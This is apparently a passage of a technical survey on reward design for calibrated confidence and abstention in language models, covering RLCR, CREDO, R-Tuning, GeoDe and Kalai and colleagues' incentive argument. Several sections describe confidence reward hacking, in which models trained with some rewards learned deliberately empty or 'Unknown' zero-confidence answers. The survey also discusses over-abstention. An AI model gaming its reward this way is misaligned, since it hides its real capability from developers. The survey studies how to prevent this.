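The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. An automatic checker then grades the answer. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is the grade (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The total reward is the correctness reward minus the Brier score. A correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% scores −0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01.

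Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\bigl(1 - (1-c)^2\bigr) - (1-p)c^2$$
$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}[R]} = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c = p$, so the average reward for a given answer is highest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. That average is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises it. When $c = p$, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, and one with a 40% chance gets 0.16.

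The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, 32 in these experiments, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Each reward applies to the whole response, so training adjusts the reasoning, the answer and the confidence together.

### RLCR in and out of domain

Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. Answering such a question normally requires two paragraphs. The researchers kept both in a third of the examples, one in another third and neither in the rest, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost without error.

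The strongest baseline used two models with seven billion weights each. The first learned to answer questions using only the correctness reward, and the second learned from graded answers to predict whether the first was right. The table shows the results for the models trained on HotpotQA.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE |
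|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the model trained on correctness alone gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence.

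On the six other question sets, RLCR roughly halved the average ECE to 0.21, which is still large, and the errors went in both directions. The model got 91.3% of CommonsenseQA right with an ECE of 0.30. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, it must have been underconfident. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it got 12.1% right with an ECE of 0.34, so it was overconfident. Its confidence apparently stayed too close to the middle on unfamiliar questions. Correctness-only training had a lower ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but only because a model that is always nearly certain looks calibrated on easy questions.

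RLCR did less well in mathematics. It matched the two-model baseline's ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.67, compared with the baseline's 0.78. The model's analyses of its own solutions were often generic, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 500 examples with more specific analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This raised AUROC to 0.78 but cut accuracy on five other question sets from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

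The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the HotpotQA-trained model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR's confidence can also help choose among several sampled answers. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote, averaged over seven question sets. But the confidences are not fully consistent with one another. Only one of several conflicting answers can be right, so their confidences should total at most 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on less familiar questions.

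The gains also depend on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36, and RLCR's AUROC was only 0.58.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR needs its correctness term because the Brier penalty alone, $-(c-z)^2$, can favor deliberately wrong answers over honest attempts. A model that has probability $p$ of answering correctly, and reports $p$ as its confidence, receives an average reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.24 at $p = 0.6$. If it deliberately answers wrong with 0% confidence, it receives 0, the highest possible reward. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier penalty, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

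This loophole can remain even when the reward includes a correctness term. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call it confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. They consider any reward that pays $f(c)$ for a right answer at confidence $c$ and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. The reward is safe if it meets three conditions:

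$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1},$$
$$\text{this common value is never positive},$$
$$f(c) \ge g(c) \quad \text{as } c \text{ approaches } 0.$$

The first two conditions ensure that the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $c$ equals its true probability $p$ of being right. At a fixed $p$, the average reward is $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. If it peaks at $c = p$, its slope there must be zero, so $p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$, which rearranges into the first condition. The second condition ensures that, as confidence rises, the reward for a right answer never falls and the reward for a wrong answer never increases, so $c = p$ is a maximum rather than a minimum.

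The third condition gives the model a reason to try. An honest model earns $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$ on average. When we differentiate this, the terms containing $f'$ and $g'$ cancel because of the first condition, leaving

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p).$$

Improving an answer's chance of being right therefore raises the expected reward only if a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence rises, the gap between the two rewards is smallest near zero confidence, so checking the condition there is enough.

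Now suppose we multiply RLCR's Brier penalty by a weight $k$, to put more emphasis on calibration:

$$f(c) - g(c) = \bigl(1 - k(1-c)^2\bigr) - \bigl(-kc^2\bigr) = 1 - k + 2kc.$$

At zero confidence the gap is $1 - k$, so any weight $k$ above 1 breaks the third condition. RLCR uses a weight of 1, the largest safe value. With a weight of 2, an honest attempt earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. If the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, it earns an average of −0.12 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate failure.

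The logarithmic score, at any weight, can also make deliberate failure earn more reward than trying to answer correctly, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. When it has the same weight as the correctness reward, deliberate failure earns more reward on average whenever the probability of a right answer, $p$, is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. The table gives the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed and on two sets of mathematics problems.

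| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR (Brier weight 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
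| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Late in training, some of its responses were "Unknown" with zero confidence. This problem can be hard to spot during development, because overall accuracy may keep rising while the model stops answering the hardest questions.

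The same reward did almost no damage on Big-Math, even though the model got only a third of the hard problems right. The conditions show when failing on purpose would earn more reward, but not whether the model will learn to do it during training. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with a logarithmic version of RLCR. On an artificial task of guessing the next draw from five options, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence every time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version still reached 59.5% accuracy, only slightly below RLCR's.

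Developers can still use the logarithmic score if they set a minimum for the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues gave the score a weight of about 0.19, which is safe for confidences above 1/203, and their format allowed none below 1/202. Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

Answering "Unknown" to a question the model is very unlikely to get right may be what a user wants, but it is a defect when it arises by accident in training meant to improve reasoning, because the model stops practising on the questions it most needs to learn. The researchers show how to set a confidence threshold below which abstaining earns the model more reward, and prove that every safe reward can be built from bets on whether to abstain.

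### The cost in accuracy

Even a safe reward can slow learning on hard questions. In RLCR, the reward for a right answer is $2c$ higher than for a wrong one at the same confidence $c$. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, whereas under the correctness reward it is always 1. Once a model has learned to give low confidence on hard questions, answering them correctly adds less to its reward.

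Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reran RLCR and compared its accuracy with that of correctness-only training. Wang and colleagues made the same comparison in their study of confidence in reasoning models. All figures below are for questions similar to the training data.

| Study | Model | Subject | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
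| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Mathematics | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 70.6% | 68.2% |
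| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Code | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 64.2% | 65.3% |

RLCR was less accurate in seven of the eight comparisons, by less than three points except for a seven-point loss with Llama. On unfamiliar question sets, it was sometimes more accurate and sometimes less.

Other safe rewards can reduce accuracy more. Tan and colleagues designed a family of these rewards, which penalise overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees, and found that the trained models generally tended toward one or the other as expected. Most kept their accuracy. But under the reward that penalised overconfidence most, Qwen2.5-3B got only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems right, compared with 53.1% under correctness-only training. This reward gives only about half as much as RLCR for an honest attempt at a hard question, which may have contributed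 to the lower accuracy.

Lee and Lee tried to reduce the loss of accuracy and the remaining overconfidence. In their method, RL-ARC, the model also states how confident it is in its reasoning. The method penalizes high reasoning confidence when the answer is wrong, and any gap between reasoning confidence and answer confidence when the answer is right. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was about the same as under RLCR, AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.76 to 0.83, and ECE on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.22 to 0.17. With the Llama model, RL-ARC recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.7%.

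However, with the extra penalties, the model no longer earns the most reward by stating its true chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model earns the most by stating about 48%. RL-ARC may therefore improve calibration partly by lowering the confidence of models that start out overconfident. That would help less, or do harm, with a model that was already calibrated.

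### Why stated confidence stays bunched

RLCR can only evaluate the confidence scores a model writes, and the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested rarely wrote low ones. The researchers say that reinforcement learning has trouble changing this.

They treat the stated confidence as a choice from a list of values. The model writes value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, which depends on an internal score $\eta_i$. Let $u_i$ be the average calibration reward for writing that value, and $J$ the average over all values. The gradient, which tells training how far to adjust the score, is

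$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

The gradient towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already writes it, however good the value is. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability 0.99 and "30%" with probability 0.01. Writing "30%" would cut the expected Brier penalty from 0.63 to 0.21, but the gradient towards it is only about 0.004. If the model wrote both numbers equally often, the gradient would be about 25 times larger. Training also has to estimate the gradient from a few samples. With eight responses to the question, there is a 92% chance that none of them includes "30%", and then the samples give no information about how that value would score.

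A model can still reduce its ECE by moving between the few confidence values it already uses, without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, and the model used few different values for any one question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

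The stall in AUROC during training makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Across the eight mathematics sets used for final testing, AUROC rose from 0.72 before any reinforcement learning to 0.82 after RLCR, so the model did learn to better distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

By contrast, the RLCR model that Damani and colleagues trained used the whole range of confidence on HotpotQA, with many answers between 40% and 80%. They started from a pre-trained model and removed evidence from most of the questions, which gave the model a visible reason for doubt. Wang and colleagues used ordinary mathematics problems and started from a model already trained to reason. Damani and colleagues got a weaker result with Qwen3-8B on their own data, which suggests that the starting model matters, but nobody has varied the starting model and the training questions separately.

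If the problem is that the model's confidence scores vary too little at the start, supervised training can add variety. Wang and colleagues do this with a preliminary stage called CalibSFT. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between its own grade (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the question's success rate. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the right answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The targets still average 40%, the success rate, but training on them also teaches the model to give right answers more confidence than wrong answers to the same question.

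The model gets many questions entirely right or wrong, so 61% of the targets are 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore select equal numbers of responses for each target value. They train the model to reproduce the confidence in all the responses, but the reasoning and answer only in the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. They then run ordinary RLCR training.

| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: ECE |
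|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

CalibSFT alone improved calibration everywhere, but on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well than before training. Reinforcement learning reversed that loss. Combining CalibSFT with four other reinforcement learning methods also improved their average ECE, AUROC and accuracy, and it nearly halved RLCR's average ECE on Gemma4-E2B, from 0.23 to 0.12. When confidence was limited to "low", "medium" or "high", CalibSFT improved RLCR's ECE less than it did with percentages, but it improved AUROC more. Most of the extra work is sampling and grading 50 responses to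 every training question.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence separately

RLCR gives a single reward to the whole response, so a correct answer can earn a high reward even if its stated confidence is poor. A right answer with 50% confidence earns 0.75, while a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, even though 0% is the ideal confidence for a wrong answer. Training may then reinforce the "50%" because it came with a right answer.

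One solution is to train only the confidence. Rewarding Doubt (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) does this with a logarithmic score. Tan and colleagues describe the score as clipped, meaning that the penalty for a confident mistake is limited. Because the method doesn't reward correctness, it has to avoid training the answers. If the score also shaped the answers, the model could again increase its reward by making deliberate mistakes.

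Researchers disagree about how well this works on reasoning models. Damani and colleagues tested a version that started from their correctness-trained model and used the Brier score to reward only the analysis and the confidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. Wang and colleagues trained confidence in a second stage on Qwen3-8B and got results close to RLCR's in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.82. On other subjects, their two-stage method had a lower ECE than RLCR, at 0.24 against 0.31.

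The models' starting points may explain the difference. Damani and colleagues' correctness-trained model always gave confidences between 85% and 100%, with an AUROC of 0.50, so the second stage had almost no variation to use. Wang and colleagues' model already had an AUROC of 0.73 in mathematics.

DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, trains the answer and the confidence together but rewards them separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness, and scores the confidence by its distance from a target that, as in CalibSFT, combines the answer's grade with the success rate for the question. DCPO uses the plain distance instead of its square, so its confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the grade and success rate have equal weight, the target is 80% after a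 right answer and 30% after a wrong one, and the model gets the highest average reward by always reporting 80% confidence.

Comparisons of DCPO with RLCR have given mixed results. With Qwen3-8B in mathematics, Fan and colleagues found that DCPO was more accurate (72.2% against 68.2%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.22 against 0.16). Wang and colleagues found that DCPO was less accurate (64.7% against 65.3%) but better calibrated (an ECE of 0.12 against 0.14).

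### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues argue that changing the reward can't solve the whole problem, because written numbers are a poor way to train confidence. Sampling the number adds noise. If a model writes "60%" half the time and "80%" the other half for the same answer, its expected Brier penalty is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote "70%". A model can avoid this noise by always writing the same number in a given situation, but the models they tested used only a few different numbers. Calibration error also can't be backpropagated through a sampled number to the model's weights, so training can score the sampled numbers but can't directly calculate how to improve them.

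Their method, CREDO, replaces the written number with two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After its answer and analysis, the model computes a probability for each, and the confidence is the high token's share of the two:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}.$$

This value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is computed without sampling. It is also differentiable, so training can calculate exactly how each weight affects it. CREDO directly reduces the squared distance between $c$ and its target, as in supervised learning, while reinforcement learning continues to train the answer and the analysis. The correction still shrinks when $c$ is close to 0 or 1, so an extremely overconfident model will change slowly at first. But every response provides a correction, so training doesn't depend on the model sampling a rare number.

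The target is again halfway between the answer's grade and the question's success rate, measured here over eight responses. This makes the targets less noisy but biases them. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time and can tell that one particular answer has a 90% chance of being right. Under this target, it scores best by reporting a confidence of about 73%.

CREDO also uses the confidence to improve the answers by giving more weight in training to responses with surprising results, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success. The table shows averages over three training runs of Qwen3-8B for each subject.

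| | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE | Code: accuracy | Code: AUROC | Code: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 70.6% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 58.1% | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 55.3% | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.93 | 0.10 | 60.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

CREDO's advantage in ECE on code is within the variation between runs, but its lead in mathematics is clear. When each model answered only the half of the mathematics questions on which it was most confident, CREDO got 98.6% right and RLCR got 95.2%. CREDO's confidences also take many more values, which gives 372 possible cut-offs for deciding which answers to accept, compared with 15 for RLCR.

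Removing the sampling from RLCR closes only a little of this gap. When Fan and colleagues averaged over the digits the trained RLCR model might have written, instead of using the one it did write, AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but ECE did not improve. When they kept the two tokens but trained them through a reward, ECE rose to 0.26. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore depends on training the confidence directly.

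A simpler method comes fairly close to CREDO. In one run, the researchers trained the model's answers with the correctness reward alone and added a small separate output to predict whether each answer was right. In mathematics, this method had an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.09 and 0.93 for CREDO in the same run. CREDO's advantage was larger in code, where its ECE was 0.05 and the simpler method's was 0.13.

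The gain in accuracy looks more fragile than the gain in calibration. The accuracy gain held over three runs at the chosen settings, but when the researchers changed the weight of the calibration loss, accuracy in mathematics dropped from 75.3% to about 71%, roughly what correctness-only training achieved in that run. Calibration remained good at every weight above zero.

CREDO was also better calibrated than RLCR on average when the researchers trained on one subject and tested on the other. After training on code, CREDO's average ECE in mathematics was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for RLCR. But it was worse on some of the easier sets. On the test questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, CREDO's ECE was 0.13 and varied a lot between runs, while RLCR's was 0.03.

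A user who sees only the model's text loses most of the benefit, because the text contains one of two tokens but not their probabilities. The company running the model has to calculate the confidence and display it. If the model instead writes its confidence as a number, users can read it directly and copy it along with the answer.

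## Training a model to abstain

A model can also act on its uncertainty by declining to answer. An abstention is easy to understand because it involves no number, and the reader doesn't have to decide how much confidence is enough. Instead, training sets how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model gives it.

A model may have two reasons to abstain. It may not know the answer, as with the birthday of an obscure person, or the question may be one that nobody could answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives an example of the second case, a problem that defines $x$ by the equation $\cos(\arctan(x)) = x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$ without saying what $y$ is.

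A question that one model should decline because it doesn't know the answer may be easy for another, so the training labels have to come from grading the answers of the model being trained. Every model should decline a question that has no answer, so people can label these questions once and reuse the labels. Most of the methods below deal with gaps in the model's knowledge, while Abstain-R1 deals with questions that have no answer.

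### Refusal-aware fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning pairs every question with a correct answer, including questions about facts the model never learned. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) argues that this teaches the model to guess, because the training data contains no examples of admitting ignorance. The paper's method, refusal-aware instruction tuning, adds such examples.

The model first answers every question in the training set once. The researchers use the answer key to split the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong. Each training example then contains the question, the correct answer, a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and a reply. The reply is "I am sure" for questions the model got right and "I am unsure" for the others. The researchers then train the model on these examples with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

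This version still trains the model to write answers it didn't know, with a warning attached. A variant replaces the correct answer with an admission of ignorance, and later researchers have commonly done this with "I don't know".

Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning on OpenLLaMA-3B and on Meta's original LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They measured average precision, which is calculated by ranking the answers by confidence and averaging the accuracy of the top-ranked answers as the list gets longer. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The gains were at most 2.3 points for the two smaller models but often over 10 for the largest. On unfamiliar subjects in ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the largest model scored 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and 77.3 with R-Tuning. But the 7-billion-weight model scored 78.1 there with ordinary fine-tuning, so an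 unusually weak baseline may explain part of the larger model's gain.

A second version needs no answer key. The model answers each training question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure". The 13-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 80.9 on the same ParaRel questions. An ordinary fine-tuned model that answered each test question ten times, with agreement as its confidence, scored 69.1. Training on uncertainty worked better than measuring it for each test question, and used less computation at test time. The even split is arbitrary, though, because it labels half the questions "unsure" regardless of how many the model knows.

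After R-Tuning, the largest model also declined 96% to 98% of questions on three unanswerable sets, which had false premises, invented concepts or no known answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, it declined 2% to 12%, even though the prompt allowed it to decline. These sets contained only questions that the model should decline, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### Over-abstention

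Over-abstention means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. One cause is unreliable training labels. R-Tuning labels each question as known or unknown from a single attempt, so a lucky guess counts as known and a formatting error counts as unknown. Two questions that the model is equally likely to answer correctly can then get opposite labels, which gives the model contradictory training signals.

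An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove these cases using the model's hidden states. Their method, GeoDe, starts with the model's graded answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The researchers train a linear probe to predict from the hidden state at the end of the question whether the answer will be right. The probe draws a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, and the distance of a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ from it is

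$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights. Among the tenth of questions closest to the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so it could hardly tell known questions from unknown ones. GeoDe keeps only the quarter of the remaining training questions that lie farthest from the boundary. The model then learns to give the correct answer to questions on one side and to write "I don't know" on the other.

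The table compares GeoDe with An and colleagues' version of R-Tuning, which also trains on "I don't know" responses. The score, out of 100, combines how well the model answers questions it originally got right with how well it declines those it originally got wrong. Both methods use only TriviaQA for training.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
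| Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GeoDe | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

The choice of questions seems to matter. Training Qwen3-8B on the quarter nearest the boundary gave 73.2 on TriviaQA, compared with 77.6 for the farthest quarter. Filtering too strictly also lowered the score, which fell to 68.1 with only the farthest 6%. A simpler method is to ask each question ten times and drop any that gets both right and wrong answers. This scored 76.2, achieving nearly half of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning without a probe.

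Better labels still don't remove the trade-off between making errors and losing right answers to abstention. An and colleagues varied the share of "known" questions in a training set of fixed size and found that right and wrong answers increased together. In another test, the model answered questions from documents that contained the answers. The first three columns below come from their results. The last two show each method's score per 100 questions, with one point for a right answer and none for an abstention. An error loses one point in one column and nine in the other.

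| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention training | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | 42.4 | −188.0 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% | 49.2 | −45.2 |
| Probe labels, no filter | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 54.3 | −49.7 |
| GeoDe, probe read after the answer | 55.8% | 9.2% | 35.0% | 46.6 | −27.0 |

GeoDe made the fewest errors but gave 15 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the model without abstention training. It ranks third if each error loses one point and first if each error loses nine. With the nine-point penalty, a model that declined every question would score zero and beat them all. Whether a model abstains too much depends on how heavily errors should count, and in these fine-tuning methods the make-up of the training set determines that weight.

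### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks implicitly treat an error as no worse than an abstention. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to make things up. They published a later version in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their argument has two parts, and the first concerns pre-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a pre-trained model to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The supplement to the *Nature* article shows that this bound is close to the best possible by describing a calibrated model that nearly meets it. The model memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it either abstains or picks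 an answer at random, and it abstains as often as people write "I don't know" in the training text, regardless of what the model itself knows.

The second part explains why later training doesn't fix this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p$ on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that says "I don't know" when uncertain will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers who choose models by their scores will choose the one that guesses.

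Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades responses on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair response containing invented facts. The researchers conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

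They propose changing the main benchmarks instead, so that each question includes its scoring rule. For example, the prompt would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and would give the penalty for a mistake. Some human exams already work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. If the rule is hidden, no imperfect model can be best for every penalty, because higher penalties favour more cautious models. If the rule is in the prompt, a single model can adapt to it. The researchers call a model that does so behaviourally calibrated. Anyone can test for this by changing the threshold and counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

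The experiments for the *Nature* version test four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with varying instructions about when to abstain, according to the notes on the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in *I-CALM* on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess, to measure how many right answers it had held back. With no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered 29% and got 22% of those wrong, but it held back more than half of the answers it would have got right. Given the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

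In their own prompt, Zong and colleagues ask for a confidence, set out some principles about honesty, and state a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and held back only 19% of its right answers. Under these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%, so a model that followed them exactly would get at least 70% of its answers right. GPT-5 mini got 64.5% right, so it responds to stated payoffs only imprecisely.

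The most direct published criticism of the incentive argument concerns its evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing, but do not separate the two causes in an experiment. The study tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest response would be different. The paper presents this as a complement to the theory, not a correction. Guessing still maximises a score that does not penalise errors, but it remains unclear how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that incentive, and therefore how much new scoring rules would remove.

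### Turning a threshold into a reward

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. For a threshold $t$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer} \\ 0 & \text{for abstaining} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{for a wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

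$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. Since abstaining earns 0, the model does best by answering when $p$ is above $t$ and abstaining when it is below.

With $t = 0.75$, a mistake loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. With $t = 0$, a mistake loses no points, as on most benchmarks.

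Training with a single threshold $t$ teaches the model only whether its confidence in an answer should be above or below $t$. To train a complete confidence scale, we can average the reward over all thresholds. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$, and a separate rule shows the user the answer only when $c$ is above $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer grows very large near $t = 1$, reaching 99 points at $t = 0.99$, so we weight each threshold by $2(1-t)$, which integrates to 1 over the range from 0 to 1.

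A stated confidence of $c$ means that the rule answers at every threshold below $c$ and abstains at the rest, which contribute nothing. The average reward for a right answer is

$$\int_0^c 1 \cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = 2c - c^2 = 1 - (1-c)^2,$$

and for a wrong answer it is

$$\int_0^c -\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2.$$

Both results fit the formula $z - (c-z)^2$, where $z$ is the answer's grade. This is the RLCR reward, correctness minus the Brier score. Training a model with RLCR in effect teaches it to abstain correctly at every threshold at once, with more weight on the lower thresholds.

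### Training on every threshold at once

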